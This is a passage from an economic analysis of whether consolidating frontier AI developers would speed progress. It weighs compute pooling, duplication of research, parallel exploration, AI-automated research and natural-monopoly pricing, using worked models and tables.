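The leading developers have also stayed close in capability despite unequal computing fleets. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, within about 0.2 units of each other, or four to five months of progress. OpenAI's fleet was 2.8 times the size of SpaceXAI's at the end of 2025. By the formula above, that ratio should produce a lead of five to eight months. The observed gap is a little smaller, so extra compute seems to improve models by roughly what the formula predicts or slightly less.

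### Whether better algorithms favour large runs

The best reply to these doubts is that future algorithms may reward scale more than past ones did. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, a modern kind of network, with an older kind at several sizes. At 10^15 operations the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same error, and at 3×10^16 operations it needed 26 times less. Developers with small budgets would have seen only a modest benefit from switching. If the pattern continued to 10^23 operations, the advantage would exceed 20,000-fold, but the largest experiment used only 10^18, so that figure is a long extrapolation.

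*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while a developer has enough training compute to exploit them. When compute is the limit, capability depends on the square of training compute, so a run 3.5 times larger would score about twelve times as high on the paper's scale. The paper also raises the opposite possibility, that developers who expect no more compute might look for algorithms that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

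If algorithms were coming to favour scale, β should have risen over time. Mertens and colleagues estimated it at 0.64 for the earliest models, 0.77 for the next group and 0.80 for the latest, but this rise is too small, given the noise, to distinguish from no change.

### A national project: merging and new money

Governments have considered pooling compute on a larger scale than a company merger. In November 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates how large a training run such a project could do if it took over private compute and spent the same share of American GDP as the Apollo programme did at its peak (0.8%, now about $244 billion a year).

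They assumed three years of spending, four-fifths of it on hardware whose performance per dollar improves 30% a year. Running the chips for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed gives about 1.2×10^29 operations. That is thousands of times the compute used for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of trend. A second estimate, extrapolated from Nvidia's sales, came to 27 million H100-equivalents and 3×10^29 operations.

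Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which accounts for about one of the two years. That is slightly longer than the nine months from merging the five fleets, because the increase in compute is larger. The other year comes from higher spending, which is irrelevant to the economic step because that step holds total resources fixed. A government could also raise spending without consolidating the industry.

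The effects of merging compute and of spending more money are hard to separate, however. Berg and Ho point out that Apollo-scale spending is about what American companies were already on course to pay Nvidia. If so, the project would need little new money. Much of its advantage would come from taking chips away from other work, such as recommending videos or running cloud services, and losing that work would be a drawback of the project.

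The private build-out has since caught up with much of the plan. Berg and Ho thought the run would need 7.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone expects its data-centre capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. The head start also depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison. If training compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-4 in March 2023, it would reach 1.2×10^29 operations in mid-2029, about eighteen months after the project's target of late 2027. With fivefold growth, it would get there in mid-2028, cutting the head start to about seven months.

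### Chips, power and data

Merging companies doesn't create any chips, and chips can move between companies without a merger. For example, Anthropic rents Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was equal to a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. Such deals concentrate compute much as a merger would, but they happen only when the renter values the chips more than the owner does, which a forced merger doesn't require.

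Power limits how quickly a merged developer could put its chips to work together. At the efficiency Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's chips, 6.13 million H100-equivalents would draw about 6.5 gigawatts, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of that total, and Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. The merged developer could spread one training run over many sites and accept some loss of efficiency. If it waited for a single site instead, construction would take longer than the nine months it had gained.

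Some steps of development also have to happen in order. Before a very large training run, developers test their methods on smaller models, because a technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Berg and Ho suggest that this is part of why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. More chips allow more tests at once, but a test that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it.

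Larger runs also need more data. Korinek gives a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens (pieces of text) per parameter for the first stage of training. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a run with 3.5 times the compute should have about 1.9 times as many of each. Pooling the companies' purchased and private data would help, but they have all trained on much the same public internet, so a merger cannot double their public data. Developers can generate synthetic data or pay experts to write more, but both take money and compute, and smaller developers can do them too.

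### The users who already depend on the chips

A developer that moves chips from serving customers to training gives up output now for a better model later. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the industry could not get enough compute to meet full demand, even with record spending. While that shortage lasts, moving chips from customers to training leaves more demand unmet.

OpenAI could have doubled its research compute at the end of 2025 without a merger by closing its services to users. By the same formula, that would have given it a head start of about five months, more than half the gain from merging with four rivals. If all five developers merged and put every chip into research, their research fleet would be seven times the size of OpenAI's and the head start would reach fourteen months, but nobody could use their models in the meantime. Brynjolfsson and colleagues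 estimate that AI tools are worth $183 billion a year to American users, which implies that a 100-day shutdown would cost those users up to $50 billion. That excludes losses to businesses and to people outside the United States.

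## Do fewer developers waste less research or explore less?

The estimates of the gains from pooling compute mostly took algorithmic progress as given. Developers make that progress by running experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other laboratories. If five developers secretly run the same experiment, a single developer could have run it once and used the other four-fifths of the compute for something new. But a single developer might never try an idea that one of the five would have tried.

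### How duplication slows research

Growth economists describe research with an idea production function:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, such as known ways of training a better model, and dA/dt is the rate at which new ones arrive. L is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. φ measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones, and is positive if they help and negative if the easy ideas are already gone. λ measures how much extra effort adds. Doubling the effort doubles the flow of new ideas if λ = 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ = 0.5, because the added researchers partly repeat one another's work.

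λ can fall below 1 when research projects duplicate each other by chance. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, simulated research as darts thrown at random at a board with 100 cells, each a possible discovery. Out of 100 throws, about 36 hit a cell that another dart had already hit. By calculation, 50 throws hit 39.5 different cells on average, and 100 throws hit 63.4. Doubling the throws therefore multiplies the discoveries by 1.6, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.68. A coordinator who assigned each throw a different cell would raise λ to 1 until every cell had been hit.

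A merged developer could act as that coordinator, since its managers would know which experiments its teams had already run. But λ can also be low because the extra researchers are less able or are all waiting for the same earlier result. A merger doesn't remove these problems, which also arise inside a single laboratory. Cotra (2026) remarks in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that ten people working together achieve less than ten times what one person could in the same time.

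The equation doesn't mention the number of developers. If everyone published everything immediately, L would be the whole field's effort, and a merger wouldn't change it. The number matters because of secrecy, which forces each developer to build mainly on its own results. Suppose there are n equal developers and each learns a share s of what the others discover. Each can then draw on 1 + s(n − 1) developers' worth of research. A merged developer can draw on all n, so merging multiplies the research available to it by

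R = n / (1 + s(n − 1))

The merged developer then puts in the effort that a separate one would reach ln R / ln g years later, where g is the yearly growth factor of research effort. If φ is below 1, the merged developer's ideas are ahead by the same number of years in the long run, whatever the value of λ. The table assumes five developers and fourfold yearly growth, roughly the rate at which OpenAI's compute grew in 2024 and 2025.

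| Share of rivals' results each developer learns | Gain in available research from merging | Long-run head start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 times | 14 months |
| 25% | 2.5 times | 8 months |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 4 months |
| 75% | 1.25 times | 2 months |
| 100% | None | None |

### How much developers learn from one another

Developers hide valuable results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It would have no reason to hide results its rivals already had, so some rivals are probably spending compute to rediscover them.

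Secrets also leak. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that scientists carry knowledge with them when they change jobs, and that rivals gain a great deal of information merely from learning that a problem has been solved. They quote an estimate from a history of the transistor that, by the end of 1947, perhaps 25 organisations could have made one just from knowing it was possible. Something similar happened with reasoning models. OpenAI released its first in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and four months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a comparable model along with its method.

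Openness raises s, so it can reduce duplication without a merger. With five developers, raising s from 25% to 75% doubles the research each can draw on. In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judged the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly beneficial. His main worry was that openness could intensify a race to build advanced AI first in the longer term. Openness could also weaken the incentive to pay for research.

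Some repeated work is useful. Bostrom notes that firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill to keep up with the state of the art. A developer that never repeated a rival's experiment might struggle to use the result when it leaked. Cutting all duplication would therefore save less than the cost of the duplicated experiments.

### When rivals race for one prize

Rivals can also waste money by spending too much on the same goal. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled n identical firms racing to make one discovery. Each firm pays x at the start, which gives it a chance h(x) per unit of time of succeeding. The first to succeed takes the whole prize and the others get nothing. A firm's expected profit is

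W·h(x) / (a + r + h(x)) − x

where W is the value of the prize on the day of discovery, r is the interest rate and a is the rivals' combined chance of success per unit of time.

When more firms compete, each spends less, but the discovery comes sooner. Each firm still spends more than is best for society, because it counts taking the prize from a rival as a gain, even though society gains nothing from a change of winner. New firms also keep entering as long as they expect a profit, so too many compete.

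To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose the prize is worth $10 billion, the interest rate is 10%, and spending x billion dollars gives a success rate of √x a year.

| Arrangement | Total spending | Average wait | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | $0.53 billion | 16.5 months | $8.3 billion |
| Five laboratories under one plan | $0.33 billion | 9.3 months | $8.9 billion |
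| Five rivals | $3.9 billion | 2.7 months | $5.8 billion |

The rivals spend about twelve times as much as the five coordinated laboratories to make the discovery less than seven months sooner. This supports having one decision-maker, but it doesn't support having one laboratory.

It also supports the economic step less than it seems to, because that step holds total resources fixed. If five laboratories split the single laboratory's $0.53 billion equally, the average wait for the discovery would fall from 16.5 months to 7.4. Splitting the money helps here because each laboratory has diminishing returns and their chances of success are independent. Loury's model also allows returns to increase at first, as they would if an experiment needed a minimum number of chips. In that case, dividing the money too finely would slow the discovery.

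Frontier AI doesn't fit the winner-takes-all assumption well, since several developers sell AI models at once and a developer that comes second still has a product. The model also assumes that the prize equals the discovery's value to society. If customers keep much of that value, firms may spend too little on research even while they race. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, find too little research in their model. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, conclude only that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the best level for society. They add that the research may be too fast and take too few risks.

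### When nobody knows which approach will work

The economist Richard Nelson made the opposing case in 1961, warning in a passage that Scherer quotes that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". His example is an air force that wants a new fighter. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The air force can test several prototypes at once and finish the best.

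Scherer adds the option of testing prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. In the last column, each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
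| Five at once | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |
| Up to three in turn | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

Developing two prototypes is cheaper and faster than developing one, even though the air force discards one of them. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argued that parallel work is most worthwhile when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. AI research often looks like this, since a developer can test an idea in a small model before committing to a large training run.

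The benefit depends on the approaches being different. If five independent approaches each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67

Five copies of one approach all succeed or all fail, so the chance of any success is still 20%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but when the copies succeed, four of the five successes are redundant.

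To do better than five independent attempts, a developer that puts all the resources into one approach must therefore raise its chance of success from 20% to more than 67%. Pooling might achieve that if every attempt is failing for lack of compute, but not if the idea is wrong.

### Whether one organisation can explore as widely as five

Nelson's air force was a single organisation. In *Market Structure, Organizational Structure, and R&D Diversity*, Farrell, Gilbert and Katz (2002) ask why one firm can't do everything that several can, and coordinate the work too. The atomic bomb project did something like this. According to Scherer, American authorities initially backed five ways of producing bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was among the favourites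 in December 1941, but it proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its plant within a year.

In some markets, the number of firms makes no difference to the number of projects. Sah and Stiglitz assume that price competition is so fierce that a firm profits only if it alone succeeds. An extra project then adds to a firm's profit only if every other project fails, including the firm's own. The chance of that depends on the total number of projects, not on how many firms run them. Farrell and colleagues show that the result does not hold when firms compete less fiercely on price or form a cartel.

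Competition can make research less varied. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, a firm that moves away from its rival's approach makes it more likely that one succeeds when the other fails. This benefits society, but the firm gets no reward when only its rival succeeds, so both firms choose approaches that are too similar. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, similarly find that competition draws too many resources into the problems with the highest returns. A single owner with a good overview of the research could spread its teams more widely.

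But large organisations may not use that freedom. Farrell and colleagues identify conditions under which larger hierarchies invest in fewer projects. Suppose an unusual idea needs approval from three managers in turn, and each has a 50% chance of approving it. The chance that it goes ahead is 12.5%. If five separate laboratories each have one such manager, the chance that at least one of them tries it is 97%. Scherer also warns that trials within one organisation may resemble one another because its leaders favour certain broad approaches.

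Management is also a gamble of this kind. If a laboratory one standard deviation above average got twice as much from the same compute as an average one, the best of five would typically be about 2.2 times as productive as average. A merged developer with average management would lose that advantage, which would cancel more than half of a 3.5-fold gain in compute. It could avoid the loss only by putting the best managers in charge, and it might not know who they were until their laboratories had competed.

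Secrecy makes it hard to tell how alike the leading developers' methods are. They all train large language models, so their broad approach is the same. Their best models also have similar scores, but different methods could be equally good. GPT-5 did slightly better than Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training compute, which suggests real differences in method. The five developers therefore probably represent more than one approach but fewer than five independent ones. If there is an even chance that all five succeed or fail together, the 67% in the example falls to 44%, which is still more than double the chance with a single approach.

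### When AI does the research

All of this changes if AI does much of the research, because a developer can then add research labour by adding chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week assessment by METR that included interviews with about 15 Anthropic employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

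METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for less than half, using a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour includes work done by AI. Tadepalli reasons that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, because faster researchers have more ideas to test. If so, the extra compute deserves much of the credit.

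In the model, doubling progress with compute fixed takes 3.5 times as much labour, which is why labour has to speed up so much. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, uses a similar formula and estimates that Anthropic's researchers are now working about ten times as fast with AI. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched that speed-up by hiring any number of people.

With these exponents, if a developer gets 3.5 times as many chips for experiments but no more labour, its software progress speeds up by a factor of 3.5^0.45, or 1.8. If AI does the research and its labour grows in proportion to the chips, progress speeds up by a factor of 3.5. A developer can then gain most of the research benefit of a merger by renting chips, without taking on a rival's staff. But the model has no penalty for duplication, because its exponents sum to 1. Thousands of copies of one AI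 could well propose the same experiments, which would lower λ.

Better ideas also make better AI researchers, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose research effort is L = A·C, where C is a fixed amount of compute. The idea production function becomes

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(λ+φ)

If λ + φ is above 1, each improvement makes the next percentage gain come faster, so a developer with a larger fleet keeps pulling further ahead. If the sum is below 1, progress slows until someone adds chips. In either case, a fleet 3.5 times as large reaches any given level of A sooner by a factor of 3.5^λ, which is 1.9 if λ = 0.5. This is the best case for a single large fleet, but nobody outside the laboratories can check whether the sum is above or below 1. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns and that Anthropic redacted the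 analysis of possible bottlenecks.

Faster research could reduce the cost of choosing the wrong approach first. If every stage of Nelson's fighter programme took a tenth of the time at the same cost, testing up to three prototypes in turn would cost $87 million including delay, compared with $95 million for testing three at once. A single developer could then try one approach and switch to another if it failed. But if progress were so fast that each month of delay cost ten times as much, the two changes would cancel out and testing three at once would be best again.

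Trying approaches in turn also works only if the developer can tell when one has failed. In Nelson's example, a test flight shows whether a design works. An AI method can keep producing gains while a better one goes untried, and a rival's superior model is often the clearest sign that a better method exists. A developer without rivals would not get that sign, and with AI doing the research, it could build many generations of models on the inferior method before anyone noticed.

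## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly, and does a monopoly supply more?

If five developers each train a frontier model, they pay for five training programmes, although one finished model could serve every customer. A town has one set of water pipes for the same reason. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as seeing a future where "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water". But a monopolist chooses its own price, so a single producer can have the lowest total cost and still supply less than several would.

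### The cost test

A producer has economies of scale if its average cost falls as it produces more. If a developer spends F on training and c on running the model for each unit it sells, its total cost for Q units is

C(Q) = F + c·Q

and its average cost is F/Q + c, which falls as Q rises. A producer has economies of scope if it can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. Brookings' *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* notes that AI companies have both, since one company can make models for different uses more cheaply than several can.

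A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at lower total cost than two or more. For two firms selling q₁ and q₂, the condition is

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

With the cost formula above, the condition always holds because F appears once on the left side and twice on the right. Almost any software passes this test. The test is hard to pass only if running costs per unit rise as a firm grows, for example because the firm runs short of chips.

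The saving depends on how much of a developer's cost is fixed. Serving users took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026. If the rest is fixed, doubling the number of users would cut the average compute cost per user by a quarter at OpenAI and by more than a third at Anthropic.

Unlike the cost of laying pipes, however, F is largely the developer's choice. A company that wants to match last year's best model can spend far less than one that wants to beat this year's. The case for a natural monopoly is therefore strongest at the frontier. The natural monopoly test compares the cost of making a given quantity of the same product, so it doesn't measure how much a single firm would choose to sell or how good its product would be.

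### What one or two sellers would supply

Suppose demand for an AI service is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q the number of units sold. Each unit costs 20 to run, and each firm spends F on training.

A monopolist chooses Q to maximise (100 − Q − 20)·Q − F. It sells 40 units at a price of 60. To sell more, it would have to cut the price for everyone, and the price cut would lose more revenue than the extra sales would earn after running costs.

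Buyers value 80 units above running cost. If two firms each choose how much to sell, taking the other's quantity as given, each sells half of what the other leaves of those 80 units. Each therefore sells 26.7 units, and the price falls to 46.7.

| Arrangement | Price | Units sold | Buyers' surplus | Profit | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm that sets its own price | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 − F | 2,400 − F |
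| Two firms choosing quantities | 46.7 | 53.3 | 1,422 | 1,422 − 2F | 2,844 − 2F |
| One firm made to charge running cost | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | −F | 3,200 − F |

Two firms produce more total surplus than an unregulated monopolist if F is below 444. Above that, the second training programme costs more than the extra sales are worth. A second firm would still enter for any F up to 711, because part of its profit comes from customers it takes from the first.

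The last row has the highest total surplus whatever F is, but the firm must recover its entire training cost some other way. A higher price can solve that problem. If F is 700, a firm required to charge 30 sells 70 units and exactly covers its costs, for a total surplus of 2,450. Total surplus would be 1,700 with a monopolist free to set its price, and 1,444 with two firms. So having one producer may be efficient even though letting it choose its price is not. Utility regulators would have the job of holding the price at 30, and they would first have to find out F and the running cost.

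A defender of monopoly can reply that a firm does not have to charge everyone the same price. If it could charge each buyer the most that buyer would pay, it would sell all 80 units and total surplus would be 3,200 − F, all of it profit. Developers already do something like this by combining free access, subscriptions and usage-based prices for businesses. But they can only guess what each customer would pay, and the better they guess, the less surplus customers keep.

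### If the single developer has a better model

The example assumes that every firm sells the same product, but the main argument for pooling resources is that it produces a better product. If total resources are fixed, the fair comparison is between two developers that spend F each and one that spends 2F on a single model.

Suppose the better model is worth v more per unit to every buyer, so demand becomes P = 100 + v − Q. The monopolist's total surplus is then

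(3/8)·(80 + v)² − 2F

which matches the two firms' 2,844 − 2F when v is about 7.1. That is about a tenth of the average value of the units the two firms sell. If doubling the training budget adds more than a tenth to what a model is worth, monopoly produces more total surplus despite its higher price.

At that point the monopolist sells only 43.5 units, compared with 53.3 from the two firms, and buyers' surplus drops from 1,422 to 948. The monopolist would sell as much as the two firms only if its model were worth 26.7 more per unit. A monopoly could therefore raise total surplus while supplying less and leaving its customers worse off.

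No one has measured whether doubling a training budget raises a model's value by a tenth. Mertens and colleagues estimate how much extra compute improves exam scores, but the same improvement in score could be worth almost nothing in translation and a great deal in drug research.

### A monopolist in a whole economy

AI also changes wages, which the example leaves out. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which one group of workers does tasks that AI can do equally well. A second group, such as engineers, can either build AI or work in the rest of the economy. AI becomes worth using once it is productive enough to do the first group's tasks for less than those workers are paid.

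Jackson and Kanik prove that a monopolist supplies less AI than competing producers would, which slows adoption and lowers national output. The monopolist limits supply partly to keep the price of AI high. It is also the only employer of people who build AI, so it hires fewer of them to keep their wages down.

In one version that Jackson and Kanik plot, only the second group builds AI, the two groups are equally large, and each is equally important in the rest of the economy. If A is AI's productivity and x is the share of the second group that builds it, total output is

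Y = √[(1 + A·x)·(1 − x)]

The first bracket is the work done by replaceable workers and AI together, and the second is the work of engineers who stay outside the AI industry. Competition leads to the x that maximises Y, while a monopolist chooses the x that maximises its profit. The table gives the results for A = 4.

| | No AI | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supplied | 0 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
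| Price of AI | – | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Total output | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Wage of replaceable workers | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Wage of engineers | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Monopolist's profit | – | 0 | 0.12 |

The monopolist supplies less than half as much AI as competitive firms would, and the country loses about a quarter of the gain in output. Replaceable workers earn more than under competition, because their wage equals the price of AI. But Jackson and Kanik show that taxes and transfers could make both groups better off under competition, because there is more output to share.

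A price cap at the competitive level restores the competitive result in this model, and the monopolist still breaks even. This is easier to achieve than in the earlier example because Jackson and Kanik assume constant returns to scale and no training cost, so their AI industry is not a natural monopoly. The model shows the loss from monopoly pricing but leaves out the saving from training one AI model instead of several.

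The model also gives the monopolist and the competitors equally productive AI. Jackson and Kanik leave the question of whether monopoly would speed up AI development to future research. Their equations show that, in this version of the model, the monopolist's economy would produce as much as the competitive one if monopoly made AI about 24% more productive, raising A from 4 to about 4.9.

### How many developers the market can support

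If n firms of the kind in the worked example share a market s times as large, each earns s·(80/(n + 1))² before training costs. Firms can break even as long as n is no more than

n = 80·√(s/F) − 1

With s = 1 and F = 100, the market supports seven firms. If training becomes nine times as expensive, it supports only one. If the market also becomes nine times as large, it supports seven again.

Korinek and Vipra report in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that spending on compute for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, which reduces the number of developers a given market can support and creates a "growing force towards natural monopoly". But better models also attract more customers, and they could not tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

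Sales have grown quickly since then. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that business spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. That growth was faster than the older trend in training costs. However, higher sales don't necessarily mean higher profits, and developers may respond to a larger market by spending more on training to win it.

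Korinek and Vipra also discuss the scarcity of chips, data and researchers. They cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Owners of large platforms can train on data that others cannot get, and about 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's web crawler. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of compute and other good researchers, so new companies have to pay extra to attract them.

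Shortages like these keep newcomers out, but they do not make a market a natural monopoly. If one company bought every suitable chip, it would have no rivals even if several developers could serve the market more cheaply. The fact that there are few frontier developers is therefore weak evidence that having few is efficient.

A market can also "tip" towards one firm after years of competition, as happened with several digital platforms. Many companies lost money, most gave up, and the survivors raised their profits. Korinek and Vipra think AI shares some of the causes:

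- **Economies of scale and scope** are at least as large as for the platforms.
- **Network effects** are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join.
- **User data** helps a developer improve its models, but is not the main source of quality. If each extra batch of data helps less than the last, a firm that is behind can catch up.
- **Habit** protects whoever is ahead. In data from Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of business customers used a single model in a given month. Most of the others did over 90% of their work with one.

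Korinek and Vipra add a cause of concentration that platforms lacked. Better models speed up AI research, which in turn produces better models, and this feedback loop could outweigh all the other causes.

They are also concerned about vertical integration, in which a developer merges with its suppliers or with companies that use its models. An owner of chips or cloud services that also develops AI could refuse to supply rival developers or overcharge them. But integration can also benefit customers. Suppose that, in the worked example, a monopoly chip owner supplies computing power to a monopoly developer, at a cost to the chip owner of 20 a unit. The chip owner would charge the developer 60, and the developer would charge customers 80 and sell only 20 units. After a merger, the price to customers would fall to 60 and sales would double. Total surplus before training costs would rise from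 1,400 to 2,400. This kind of concentration increases supply, though competition among chip owners or developers would also remove a markup.

### Entry and turnover since 2023

Early assessments pointed towards monopoly because OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. Vipra and Korinek (2023) concluded in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), from the research institute RAND, drew up general criteria for natural monopoly, adapted them to how developers produce models, and applied them to the market at the time.

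By November 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra, 16 developers had a model better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons, users would have preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

Korinek and Vipra described competition as fierce, with prices that many observers thought barely covered running costs. They compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms with identical products undercut each other until the price equals running cost. In the worked example, two such firms would charge 20 and sell 80 units between them, for a total surplus of 3,200 − 2F. This is more than the surplus under an unregulated monopoly if F is below 800. But each firm would lose everything it had spent on training, so such prices can last only while investors expect profits later.

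Demirer and colleagues followed the market through 2025 using OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models from different companies.

| On OpenRouter | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 253 | 651 |
| Organisations creating models | 43 | 85 |
| Companies running models for customers | 27 | 90 |

Most of the new organisations created open-weight models. The number creating closed models had stayed at ten since April. Entry was therefore easy for companies that host open-weight models, fairly common among those that create them, and rare among closed developers, which include most of those at the frontier.

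The leaders also changed often. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025. The ten most-used models in December had about 60% of the traffic, and none of them existed in February. Frequent changes of leader make it harder for one developer to drive out the rest, but they don't rule out a natural monopoly, because the same few companies could keep replacing one another in the lead.

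Different models also led in different uses. The Herfindahl index, which is 10,000 for a monopoly, was close to 8,000 in translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 in programming, health and marketing. It was lower for all uses together. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost all of its users came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and traffic to OpenAI's and Google's main models hardly changed. Closed developers seem to have partly separate groups of customers, so each may be able to raise prices somewhat despite having several rivals.

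OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, in *AI Premium*, estimate that it handles about 2% of the world's AI use. Its customers are mostly software developers, many at young companies, who may switch models more readily than other users. The data also exclude subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### What falling prices show

In the 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of their study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of the cheapest AI model reaching a given score fell roughly a thousandfold. For models as good as GPT-4, the fall took about two years, far faster than Zhu's 40% a year at constant quality.

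Competition is only one of the causes. Demirer and colleagues, in a passage that asator reproduces in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, also name better hardware and methods that need less computation. They do not separate the effects of the three.

In the worked example, a monopolist would still pass on half of any cut in running cost. Even if running the model became free, the monopolist would lower its price only from 60 to 50, so a thousandfold fall in price would be impossible under monopoly with that kind of demand. But with some other demand curves, a monopolist charges a fixed multiple of its cost, and its price would fall in proportion to the cost.

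How companies set prices is more informative. Demirer and colleagues found that in a given week, prices changed for 10.5% of open-weight usage and 0.9% of closed usage. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and they undercut one another. Closed developers mostly kept a model at its launch price and then released a better one at a similar price.

How much a monopolist would supply also depends on how strongly customers respond to prices. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a company hosting an open-weight model raises its price by 1%, it loses about 1.1% of its traffic for that model. Much of that traffic goes to other hosts, so they expect total demand for AI to respond much less. If total demand falls by less than 1% when every price rises by 1%, a single owner of all the models could raise its revenue and cut its running costs by charging more and selling less. That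 suggests a monopolist would restrict supply from today's level, at least in the short run. Over several years, customers might respond more strongly by redesigning their work to use less AI.

Average spending per token has recently begun to fall too. It was roughly stable through 2025 because customers kept moving to better models. American businesses paid $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, according to figures from Ramp, a company that processes business spending (Fortune, 2026). Frontier models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% between early August and September. Some customers evidently decided that a cheaper model was good enough. Under a monopoly, they would have that choice only if the monopolist kept selling a cheaper model.

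### Why customers still pay for closed models

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet closed models had most of the traffic. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimated how much customers could have saved by switching to open models.

For each week between June and August 2025, they looked for closed models on OpenRouter with an open-weight alternative that was both cheaper and better on a benchmark. They then calculated what customers would have paid if everyone using such a closed model had switched. Depending on how they chose the alternative, total spending fell by between 57% and 80%, with a middle estimate of 70.6%. To extend this to the whole market, they multiplied it by their estimate of what customers worldwide would spend on such services in 2025:

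0.706 × $35.1 billion = $24.8 billion

The same market estimate gives $20.1 billion with the lowest savings rate. Two larger estimates of the market give between $24.5 billion and $48.3 billion, depending on the savings rate. All these figures assume that the rest of the market resembles OpenRouter, which accounted for about half a per cent of the $35.1 billion. Nagle and Yue also note that customers could have saved some of this money by switching to a newer closed model.

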